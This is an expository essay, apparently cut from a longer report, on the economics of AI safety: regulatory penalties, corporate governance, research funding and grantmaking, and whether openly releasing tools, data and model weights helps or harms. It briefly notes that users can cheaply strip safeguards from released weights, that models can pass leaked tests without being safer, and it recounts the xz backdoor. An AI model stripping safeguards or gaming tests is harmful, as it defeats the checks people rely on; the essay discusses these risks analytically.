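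Any such rule needs a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. In the earlier example of two companies competing for $100 billion, each gained up to $13 billion by cutting safety. If inspectors caught half of the companies that did so, the fine would have to exceed $26 billion to deter them. The largest fine under California's 2025 law on advanced AI is $1 million per violation. Amodei compares his evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf notes that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them.

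Foreign competition would also limit a law that applied only in the United States. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so they could lose the lead if a law delayed them for longer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and would pause AI research now to gain time to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely. An American law might be nearly enough if that takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

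### Public money for safety research

Safety research that rivals can use is a public good, so companies do too little of it. A government could solve this problem without regulating anyone by paying for the research and publishing it.

This works only for discoveries that companies want to use. They will adopt a cheap way to stop a model from cheating, because it improves the product, but they are less likely to adopt a test that would often delay a release. Companies can also treat better safety research as permission to go faster, as they do in Gan's model, so public funding works best alongside a limit on speed.

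Outside researchers also need access to the most advanced models, and companies control that access. A government could require companies to provide it, either by law or as a condition of government contracts. Public funding would have another advantage over much of the new philanthropy, because researchers' salaries would not depend on the price of AI shares.

### Who controls the company

Another approach is to give control to people who don't profit from going faster. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees, many of whom had valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the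 board.

The board had the legal power to act, but the company could not run without its staff and investors. The board had also given the public almost no explanation. A board with a clear safety finding, backed by an outside evaluator, might have kept more support.

In 2023 Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and would gain the power to choose most of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business has been since 2025, so the directors of both must weigh a public purpose against profit. But both companies are registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting that purpose.

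Independent directors can consider harm to outsiders that shareholders would ignore, and can refuse to release a dangerous model even when it would sell. But they can't stop a rival from releasing one, and in Gan's model one company's restraint achieved much less than a rule for all companies. So directors who put safety first could do more by supporting such a rule and opening their company to inspection before the law requires it than by slowing down alone.

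## What keeps researchers and funders from getting the work done?

A law that slowed every AI company would gain time, but somebody would still have to use that time to make AI safer. More money is available for this work than ever before. The results depend on whether able researchers are willing to change what they study, and whether funders can find them and keep them employed.

### The price of changing fields

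Scientists who move to a new subject tend to do less influential work there. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using about 26 million papers and more than a million American patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author had cited in recent work. The less the two overlapped, the further the author had moved. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away.

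Weaker scientists might move more often, so Hill and colleagues also looked at people who had an outside reason to move. Some had been building on work that turned out to be unsound, and others switched to Covid-19 research in 2020. In both groups, those who moved further had less impact. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, since experts may overlook good work by an unknown newcomer.

The penalty for changing fields is small compared with some of the differences in importance between problems. A scientist who makes the biggest kind of move is about a third as likely to produce a hit, so the move is worthwhile on average if a hit in the new field does ten times as much good as one in the old field. But the scientist ends up with fewer citations and weaker grant applications, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

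Funders can persuade scientists to change research topics, but it takes a lot of money. The economist Kyle Myers studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also reserves some money for topics it chooses and calls for applications on them. Myers compared the wording of these calls with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied. Fewer scientists applied when the topic was further from their earlier work, and more applied when the budget was larger.

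Together, these two effects show how much more money it takes to get scientists to change topics. For example, if a slightly more distant topic halves the number of applicants, and doubling the budget restores it, then the extra distance doubles the cost. Myers found that even a small change of direction required a substantial increase in expected funding. However, the targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

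Many biomedical researchers have laboratories equipped for one kind of work. Moving machine learning researchers into safety may be cheaper, because they mostly need computers, which are just as useful for studying safety. The British government's Alignment Project, which offered grants for alignment research, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Many people will apply when funding is available, though some of these applicants were probably already working on similar questions.

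### Familiar problems and short grants

Researchers can also neglect important problems within their own field. Most papers on human genes are about roughly 2,000 of the 20,000 that code for proteins. To find out why, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues trained a computer model that used each gene's physical, chemical and biological properties to predict how many papers had been written about it (*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 2018). The predictions were fairly accurate.

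Many of these properties had made a gene easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Biologists then kept working on the same genes, even after newer methods had linked many others to disease. PhD students and junior researchers who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to end up running their own laboratory. This is only a correlation, and weaker students may have ended up with the obscure genes. It is reasonable to start with whatever is easiest to study, but a mistake to keep doing so once better tools exist.

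Longer grants might encourage researchers to take more risks. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding leading American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and is lenient at the first renewal. NIH grants usually last three to five years and fund a particular project.

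The economists compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated that the institute's support raised a scientist's output by 39% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most-cited 1%. Its scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, which suggests they took bigger risks.

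The economists adjusted for past achievements, but this was not an experiment, because the institute chose its scientists for their promise. The institute also gave them plenty of money and prestige, so its patience may explain only part of the difference. A grant that suits a proven biologist may not suit a recent graduate in a new field.

A funder must also be able to promise money years ahead. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. Donors who hold AI shares could remove this risk for their grantees by setting aside the full sum at the start.

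### How ambitious should safety research be?

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wished that the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems. Braun blamed the incentives that jobs and grants create, and thanked people who had taken risks on ideas that came to nothing. The post appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum that many people in the field read.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was much less enthusiastic about ambition. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings, had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. He thought the ambitious mood around it had probably made the research worse too, and he wished people had described their progress more carefully. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had attempted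 its theoretical work, but could not think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more.

They agreed that many jobs are at AI companies, which push people towards whatever problems matter at the moment. On grants, Braun replied that funders find it very hard to judge a proposal with no short-term milestones. Steven Byrnes has funding to study the safety of brain-like AI, but Braun guessed he could earn at least ten times as much at an AI company. Braun later added that grantmakers might not be able to fix this easily, and that the same was probably true in any field. Some funders do look for such work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical research ambitious enough that it might apply even to systems far more capable than people.

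Suppose an ambitious project has a 2% chance of being worth 100 times as much as a safe one, and is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is worth twice as much, but a researcher who chooses it will probably have nothing to show an employer. A funder that supports 50 such projects has a 64% chance of at least one success, if their chances are independent, so it can bear the risk much more easily than the researcher. But if the true chance is 0.5%, the safe projects are worth twice as much on average, and nobody can measure in advance which chance is right. Braun and Shlegeris disagree mostly about how likely such projects are to succeed.

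### Organisations that ran short of money

Arkose, the nonprofit that held calls with machine learning professionals, arranged 179 of its 311 calls by emailing people with papers at three leading conferences. These people would not have to change their work much to work on AI safety. In its last year, Arkose applied to all the major funders interested in bringing people into the field, and to several minor ones. The funders gave it very little feedback, and often none. Its staff guessed that funders worried that a clumsy approach would put off senior researchers. With little money left and no clear idea what to change, the staff closed Arkose.

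AI Safety Support had run out of money two years earlier. It offered newcomers free coaching, advice and a newsletter, and handled the accounts of small projects. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of the field's smaller grants, and waited so long for an answer that his organisation's money ran out. The fund was short of money, but another donor, who could have paid for a whole year, assumed its silence meant it had doubts and held back. Hepburn didn't learn of the shortage until a few days after he announced the closure. By then he was burnt out and would not have wanted to raise money for the organisation again.

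Apart Research nearly stopped operating in 2025. It holds weekend events where people from other technical fields try AI safety research, and it helps the best of them turn their ideas into papers. By its own count, it had attracted more than 3,500 participants in two and a half years, published 22 peer-reviewed papers and placed 26 people at other organisations. One of them, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined the AI evaluator METR largely because of an Apart event.

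Apart had raised about $680,000 in the previous year, but its funding was due to end in June. It asked for $954,800 to cover the next 12 months, nearly three-quarters of it for eight staff. A minimum of $238,700 would have kept its research and events going for three months, the length of its shortest fellowships. Apart survived, but having only three months of funding would have made it hard to offer six-month fellowships.

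### Too few people to give the money away

An estimate from early 2026 put the number of AI safety grantmakers between 30 and 60. Coefficient's technical safety team gave away $140 million in 2025 with three people investigating grants, or about $47 million per person.

More grantmakers would probably find more good projects, but it is unclear how many more. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, accepted that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two. But when the team looked for projects it was missing, it found fewer excellent ones ready to start than it had expected. Julian Hazell later wrote that his team at Coefficient had tripled in size within a year and roughly tripled its grants, without any clear fall in quality. If the shortage of good projects had been a tighter limit than the shortage of grantmakers, we would expect the new staff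 to have funded worse projects. However, the team was judging its own grants, and results may take years to appear.

Grantmakers can also help create projects. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes active grantmaking, in which a funder writes a plan for a new organisation and looks for someone to start it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives because "no one owns" some important problems.

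Founders and managers are scarce partly because most training programmes produce researchers. If 500 of this year's graduates joined new ten-person organisations, the field would need 50 founders and about as many people to manage money, hiring and offices. One programme for such generalists, the Generator Residency, planned to take only 15 to 30 people in its first group in summer 2026.

Hiring more grantmakers can make this shortage worse. Sharp reports in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* that funders with AI money are recruiting people who learned their skills at nonprofits, and are willing to pay far more than those nonprofits can. A charity that loses its best manager to a foundation may be less able to use the foundation's money.

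Overwork also affects the quality of decisions. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes judging more than 200 applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has spent several times as long in some rounds and still felt short of time.

### Waiting for another funder

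The donor who misread the Long-Term Future Fund's silence made a reasonable inference from bad information. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 50% chance of being good, and that a well-funded grantmaker would approve 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones within three months. If three months pass without a grant, the donor should lower the chance to 20%. But if the grantmaker has no money, it approves nothing, so the lack of a grant is no evidence about the project and the chance stays at 50%.

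As in the stairwell problem, donors have a reason to wait even when they know a project is good. Lightcone Commons explains that donors want to be last, because if others pay for the projects that everyone likes, they can keep their own money for the ones that only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to be early because they get more of the company for each dollar.

Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026 by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, tries to solve this by splitting costs among funders. It uses the S-process, a method that Lightcone staff and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each project, and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more. Funders can do the same for projects, or for the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. A program then calculates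 where each funder's money should go.

When several funders want to support the same project, each pays in proportion to its total giving. Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million. The first wants a project to get up to $100,000, and the second wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000, paying $75,000 and $25,000 respectively, and the second funder pays the other $50,000 alone.

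The rule still leaves funders some reason to hold back. If the second funder hid its interest in the first $100,000, the other would pay for all of it. Mowshowitz thinks people who tried such tricks would be noticed, so the method relies partly on trust and reputation. A conditional promise can also help. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders gave $10 million, so each of them knew that waiting could lose the projects Tallinn's money too.

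In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Dustin Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million, and most of the rest was to come from two funds and two anonymous donors. Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first grants. Two months is fast for philanthropy, but speed is useful only if the decisions are good, and it is too early to tell because the funded projects have barely begun.

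Evaluators earn 2% of the money funders give on their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. On $20 million, the evaluators would share up to $400,000, enough to make careful work worthwhile. But the fee also gives them a reason to recommend what funders already like. Unlike evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they can ignore applications outside the areas they know, which should leave them more than nine minutes for each one they review.

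A funder can give chosen people a budget to spend immediately on projects that cannot wait. If evaluators later recommend a project funded this way, the next round repays that budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes similar advance payments, called speculation grants. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, some of these were larger than the amount the fund's evaluators eventually recommended. Occasional overpayment may be acceptable if it keeps good projects going.

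### Spending through more people

Regranting also spreads the work. A donor gives a budget to someone who knows the field, and that person chooses the grants, often alongside another job. One regrantor on Manifund gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, to keep it going between larger grants. In explaining the grant publicly, the regrantor relied heavily on what colleagues thought of the group's leader. Such knowledge lets a regrantor move quickly, but relying on it favours people who already know the right people.

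Manifund's evidence that regranting works is mostly a list of successes. *Regranting in 2026* includes an organisation that received early money from Manifund's regrantors and later raised about $20 million from investors, which Manifund counts as roughly a tenfold return. But the organisation already had $2 million from larger funders. The amount raised is also a poor measure of safety, because investors pay for expected profits.

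Some people would spend much more, hiring researchers away from AI companies as those companies hired them away from universities. Most senior machine learning researchers at the companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year, so hiring 1,000 of them for safety work would cost up to $1 billion a year. They would stay close to their existing expertise, which should limit the pivot penalty. They would still need managers and computing power, and the companies might raise salaries to keep them.

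Others would pay for films, advertising and lobbying, because those industries can already handle billions of dollars. The AI industry spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000. But money does not guarantee an audience. *The AI Doc*, a documentary, opened in 786 American cinemas and sold only about 64,000 tickets. Much of the new money is also restricted. For example, American charitable foundations cannot pay for election campaigns.

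### Does the field fund itself?

*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that much of this spending benefits the people who do it. It reports that Coefficient gave nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health. It argues that AI safety is neither tractable nor neglected, and that the money mainly supports a small community's conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

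Anthropic's value of around $1.5 trillion, which Jacobin cites, is weak evidence that AI safety is not neglected. That value reflects what investors expect to earn from selling AI, and very little of it pays for work that could replace a safety grant. The lack of a technical plan for safe AI also does not show that research is hopeless, since people often fund research because they have no plan yet.

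Jacobin's claim that safety research can make AI more capable is better supported. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them more useful as well as better behaved. A grant for such work may speed up the technology it was meant to make safer, so funders should subtract that harm from the benefit.

Close ties between the people who give and receive grants are a more serious concern than spending most of a grant on salaries, which is normal for research. Lightcone Commons named seven evaluators for its first round. Two help to lead, or helped to found, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which relies on donations. Another runs both funds that contributed to the round, and a fourth is Habryka, whose organisation receives grants from Manifund's regrantors. In a small field, the people best able to judge a project will often know its staff. But they may also share the same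 blind spots, and outsiders have little reason to trust them. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the related complaint that the movement has grown too close to the companies.

Funders could test for favouritism by asking experts from outside the community to score a sample of anonymised applications. If these experts consistently preferred projects that insiders had refused, funders would have good reason to bring in more outside reviewers. Anonymous scoring would work less well for very young organisations, because much depends on who runs them.

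### Good reasons to say no

Funders may be right to reject an application. In 2023, Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications requesting roughly $150 million in total. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of grants worth making by the standards of earlier rounds, and thought they might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. By that evaluator's standards, at least 80% of the money requested was for projects not worth funding. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that Lightspeed recommended only $9.62 million in grants, so many applicants who met the standard also went unfunded.

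Funders could reasonably doubt how much difference Arkose and Apart made, despite the achievements both listed. People rated their calls with Arkose before they had time to do much as a result. Someone capable enough for METR to hire might have got the job without Apart's help. Apart warned that its weekend events might produce fewer new ideas over time. A funder could also accept every figure in these appeals and still think another project would do more with the money.

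Explaining refusals takes time too. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme, reports 654 applications and 42 grants. Spending half an hour on feedback for each of the 612 unsuccessful applications would take one person nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Detailed reasons can also start arguments or teach applicants to write what evaluators want to read.

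But the announcement did give general reasons why Alexander's programme had turned down many good ideas. It could not investigate them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest or lacked the money. Without writing a full review, a funder could tell each applicant which of these reasons applied. If the Long-Term Future Fund had told AI Safety Support that it was short of money, Hepburn could have passed the message on to the donor who was waiting for the fund's decision.

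## Does releasing work openly let others continue it?

When an organisation such as Arkose runs out of money, other people can carry on its work only if they can find and use it. The best evidence on whether publishing the work helps comes from biology, where economists have tracked what happened when genes, mice and cells became easier for other scientists to use.

### Genes that a company sequenced first

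Around 2000, two groups were racing to read the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its results online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, disclosed its draft in 2001 but kept control of any genes the public project had not yet reached. Academics could study these genes for free, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them, such as a test for an inherited disease, had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for its data, even though everyone expected the public project to make the same genes free by 2003.

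In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used this episode to measure how temporary restrictions affect follow-on work. Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, for up to two years. She found that by 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

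The restrictions explain only part of this gap, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance and Celera's were less promising on average. Williams therefore compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project made 1,047 of them freely available in 2002 and another 635 in 2003, and the two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. Yet scientists still knew less about the second group in 2008, as if it had permanently lost a year of research. Across all the tests, Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

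This doesn't show that Celera did more harm than good. After it entered the race, the public project moved its deadline up from 2005 to 2003. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release the genes immediately, which would have kept the incentive to sequence them quickly without restricting their use.

Openness helps researchers who already want to work on a subject, but the data also show that it achieves little without them. At least half of all human genes had no papers of this kind between 2001 and 2009, although nearly all of them were free to use.

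### Cheaper mice

Openness can, however, attract researchers from elsewhere. In the 1990s DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering mice for medical research. Academics who wanted to use these mice had to get costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that reduced this to a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

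Scientists who create a new strain of mouse publish a paper about it, and others who use the mouse normally cite that paper. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to 2,171 such papers. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the rest showed what would probably have happened without the agreements. Once there had been time for new research to appear, the agreements raised yearly citations by 30%. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

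Most of the extra citations came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a particular mouse before rose by 38%, compared with 13% for those who had, and the smaller rise could have been chance. The new papers also covered more subjects. A laboratory that already has a licence can keep using a mouse in familiar ways, but a laboratory without one may not pay a large fee to try an unusual idea.

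In the published version of the study, Murray and colleagues (2016) did not find that cheaper access discouraged people from creating new mice, even though patents exist to reward invention. Many of the inventors were probably academics, who have other reasons to create mice, so a company that depends on licence fees might respond differently.

### Cells in a public library

Scientists sometimes make little use of a material even though nobody restricts it. Biological resource centres store cells and microbes, check that each sample is correctly labelled, and send copies to any qualified laboratory. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia.

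A library of research materials took over three collections of cells in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two research institutes were short of money, and the scientist in charge of the third collection changed jobs. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, compared 108 papers about these cells with 108 closely related papers, most from the same journals and years, whose materials had not moved. The papers about the cells had more than three times as many citations, but scientists tend to preserve their most useful materials, so this difference is weak evidence of the library's effect. Furman and Stern therefore also looked at how citations to the papers about the cells changed after each collection moved, and found that they rose by between 57% and 135%, depending on the method.

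Nobody held patents on these cells, and scientists could already request them from the original collections, so the increase came from easier access and greater trust. Biologists had reason to be wary because dozens of the cell lines they used in the 1970s had turned out to be contaminated with HeLa, a fast-growing line of cancer cells. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, citations rose by 116% for papers in lesser-known journals, where a check on the cells probably mattered more, and by 70% for papers in leading ones.

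A library also keeps materials until somebody needs them. In the late 1960s biologists discovered a heat-loving microbe in a Yellowstone hot spring and deposited it in the American collection, although it had no practical use. More than 15 years later Kary Mullis used it to develop PCR, the method of copying DNA that laboratories later relied on to test for Covid-19. Work on a neglected problem may have to wait as long for someone to continue it, and the people who did it may have moved on by then.

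The studies of mice and cells relied on citations, which are an imperfect measure of progress. Some researchers may have switched to the newly available material from something just as good, in which case citations would overstate the gain to science as a whole. But Williams found the same pattern in diagnostic tests, which patients can use.

### When a project loses its developers

Anyone may copy and change open-source software, so the licence doesn't stop others from continuing a project, but someone still has to take it over. Programmers describe a project's dependence on a few people by its truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss (for example, if they were hit by a truck) would put the project in serious trouble.

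*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 315 of them (16%), all the developers in the "truck factor", the smallest group whose loss would put a project in serious trouble, had left at some point. New developers took over 128 of these projects, so about 41% survived. Most of the new developers stepped in because they used the software themselves. The main difficulties they reported were a lack of time and getting permission to change the original code.

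The survival rate is probably lower for less popular software, which has fewer users who might rescue it. *Myth* (2024), a follow-up study, argues that even 2,000 projects are too few to represent open-source software as a whole. A tool for AI safety research may have only a few dozen users, and perhaps none of them has time to maintain it.

A successor can also intend harm. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a file-compression program included in most Linux systems, almost alone and without pay. In 2022 several people complained online that updates were too slow and urged Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, to hand over control. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work since 2021 and became a joint maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions of xz with a hidden backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on many of the world's servers.

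Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Most Linux users had not yet received the compromised versions. The earlier complaints about the maintainer's slow progress may have been part of the plot, and nobody has publicly established who was behind it. Hardly anyone had the job of inspecting the code, even though it was publicly available the whole time.

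### What a successor needs

Someone who takes over a research project needs more than a copy of the final report:

- A licence. Code that someone posts without one usually remains under copyright, so others can read it but generally can't adapt and republish it.
- The data. Tim Vines and colleagues asked the authors of 516 biology papers for their data in a 2014 study. Among those who said what had happened to it, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% for each year since publication.
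- Documentation. A newcomer has to know how to run the code and why its authors built it that way.
- Failed attempts. Annie Franco and colleagues followed up 221 social science experiments and found in 2014 that researchers had never written up about two-thirds of those that showed no effect. A successor who doesn't know about such results may repeat them.
- A named maintainer, who can answer questions, accept corrections and pass on control to somebody trustworthy.
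- Money. Most countries pay for a national collection of microbes, but much open-source software depends on people's spare time.

Preparing a handover is cheap compared with the research itself. At the salaries in Apart Research's appeal, paying one person to do it for three months would cost about $22,000. But an organisation that closes because it has run out of money is unlikely to have $22,000 left, so a funder that wanted its grantees' work to survive would have to set the money aside at the start.

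### Who has reused AI safety work?

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a toolkit for testing what AI models can do. Researchers use it to give a model a series of tasks, score the results and record everything the model did. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests.

Other organisations have come to depend on Inspect. According to AISI, which developed it, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR had released its own testing platform, Vivaria, but later moved to Inspect and built further tools on top of it. Other governments' institutes also use Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code. Much of this is AISI's own account of its success, but the fact that Apollo and METR replaced their own software with Inspect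 is good evidence of reuse.

Inspect also has most of what a successor needs: an open licence, documentation, government funding and a known lead developer. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, described leading its development while on the institute's staff. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, and work on Inspect has continued. This is a weaker test than the cases Avelino and colleagues studied, because Allaire is still involved.

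In June 2026 the institute also released an engineering playbook. It covers how to run untrusted code safely, control access to AI companies' models, manage costs and host very large models. Every team that tests advanced AI needs this infrastructure, and most have built it from scratch because few people document how they did it. The playbook could save them months, but the announcement describes only potential users.

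Mozilla's *ROOST* announced a nonprofit that would build and maintain free safety tools, for example to remove child sexual abuse material from AI training data. Its plan to maintain the tools and help people use them addresses a common reason released software is abandoned. However, a launch announcement by one of the nonprofit's backers cannot show whether the plan worked.

TransformerLens, a library that lets researchers see and change what happens inside a language model as it runs, has a longer record. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic and finding that independent researchers had no good tools for such work. Others have used it to search automatically for the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, and to build SAELens, another popular interpretability library. Nanda has handed over the maintenance of TransformerLens to other people. The library gave outsiders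 a capability that had mostly existed inside companies, much as the agreements on mice brought in new laboratories.

Reuse shows that people found a tool helpful, but not that it made anyone safer. Buck Shlegeris thinks mechanistic interpretability has probably drawn researchers away from more useful work. If he is right, a library that made this research easier may have drawn away more of them.

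Organisations leave records as well as tools. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. Anders Sandberg wrote a final report on its history, successes and mistakes, with advice for anyone starting a similar institute. The report is useful because people seldom publish such a frank account of a closure. However, the institute's work has continued mainly through its papers and former staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, began there and became independent in 2021, three years before the report. A written record can't easily replace people who know how to do the work, though it may help when they are no longer around.

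### Why people keep their work to themselves

Sharing takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. In a study published in 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed American geneticists. Of those who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Among geneticists who admitted refusing a request, 80% said sharing would have taken too much effort, and more than half said they wanted to protect their own chance to publish further papers.

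Furman and Stern add that scientists may also not want to help someone whose experiment could undermine their results. A resource centre avoids this problem because the original scientist no longer decides who gets the material. A funder could do something similar by requiring researchers to deposit their data and code before the final payment.

Companies have a simpler reason to withhold research, since their rivals could use whatever they publish. An AI company might lose little by sharing a test for dangerous behaviour but a great deal by sharing a cheaper way to train models. The people who benefit most from open research often have the least to offer in return, so they cannot easily persuade a company to share it.

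### True information that does harm

Some work should not be open to everyone. Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. In 2018 Canadian scientists published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. They hoped the work would lead to a better vaccine. Critics replied that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, which a decade-long vaccination campaign had eradicated.

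The scientists' supporters pointed out that experts already knew such a feat was possible. This common argument for publishing is sometimes right, but a terrorist who knows something is possible may still lack a tested method. A published success also shows the attempt is worth making.

Such decisions are especially difficult when several people could each release the information. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories independently discover a method that would do more harm than good if published. Each judges the balance correctly 90% of the time. If each decides for itself, the chance that at least one publishes is

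1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

All ten laboratories may be careful and well-meaning, but the method still becomes public because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The table shows how often the ten would make a mistake under different rules, if they were equally good at recognising useful findings and their errors were independent.

| Rule | Harmful finding gets published | Useful finding stays secret |
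|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish | 65% | Almost never |
| At least six must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 65% |

Requiring everyone's agreement therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the decision to the most pessimistic laboratory instead. A majority vote does far better in this example, but real laboratories read the same papers and share many biases, so a majority would be wrong more often than in the table. They may also not know that the others exist. A researcher can still ask a few informed people before publishing, and treat their silence as a possible sign that they made the same discovery and chose to keep it quiet.

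### Does openness make an AI race safer?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about safety methods and about an AI developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. He thought sharing source code and scientific findings would bring wide benefits at first but could make the final stage of an AI race more dangerous.

Suppose one company is 12 months ahead of its rivals. It could spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. If everyone had published their research, its lead might be only one month, and a safety measure that took longer would put it behind.

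Gan's model, in which companies that publish all their capability findings at once stop racing, seems to contradict this. But the model assumes that nobody can get ahead, while Bostrom worried that open research would keep companies close together and any of them could still win by a small margin. Real companies are likely to publish some findings and keep others secret, which is closer to what Bostrom feared.

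Safety research can usually be shared without this problem, but some of it also makes models more capable. A published test can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then pass it without being any safer. Institutes that release their testing software can avoid this by keeping some of the questions private.

### Releasing the model itself

A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives away far more than one that releases a safety tool, because anyone can then download the model, run it without supervision and train it further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt the model. A licence offers little protection. Meta's licence prohibited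 military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

A flaw in a tool like Inspect is much easier to deal with than the removal of a model's safeguards. The tool's developers can publish a correction, which most users want to install, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want to restore them.

Open weights are also valuable to safety research. Researchers need them to use TransformerLens, which examines a model's internals, and those outside AI companies often have no other way to do such experiments. But weights alone do not let others continue the original work. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which companies usually withhold. People can therefore misuse a released model even when they are unable to reproduce it.

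One compromise is staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people, or to more capable versions, as evidence of safety builds up. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people might use to produce fake news. It released the smallest of four versions in February and progressively larger ones in May, August and November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. It found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 has since become one of the models interpretability researchers study most.

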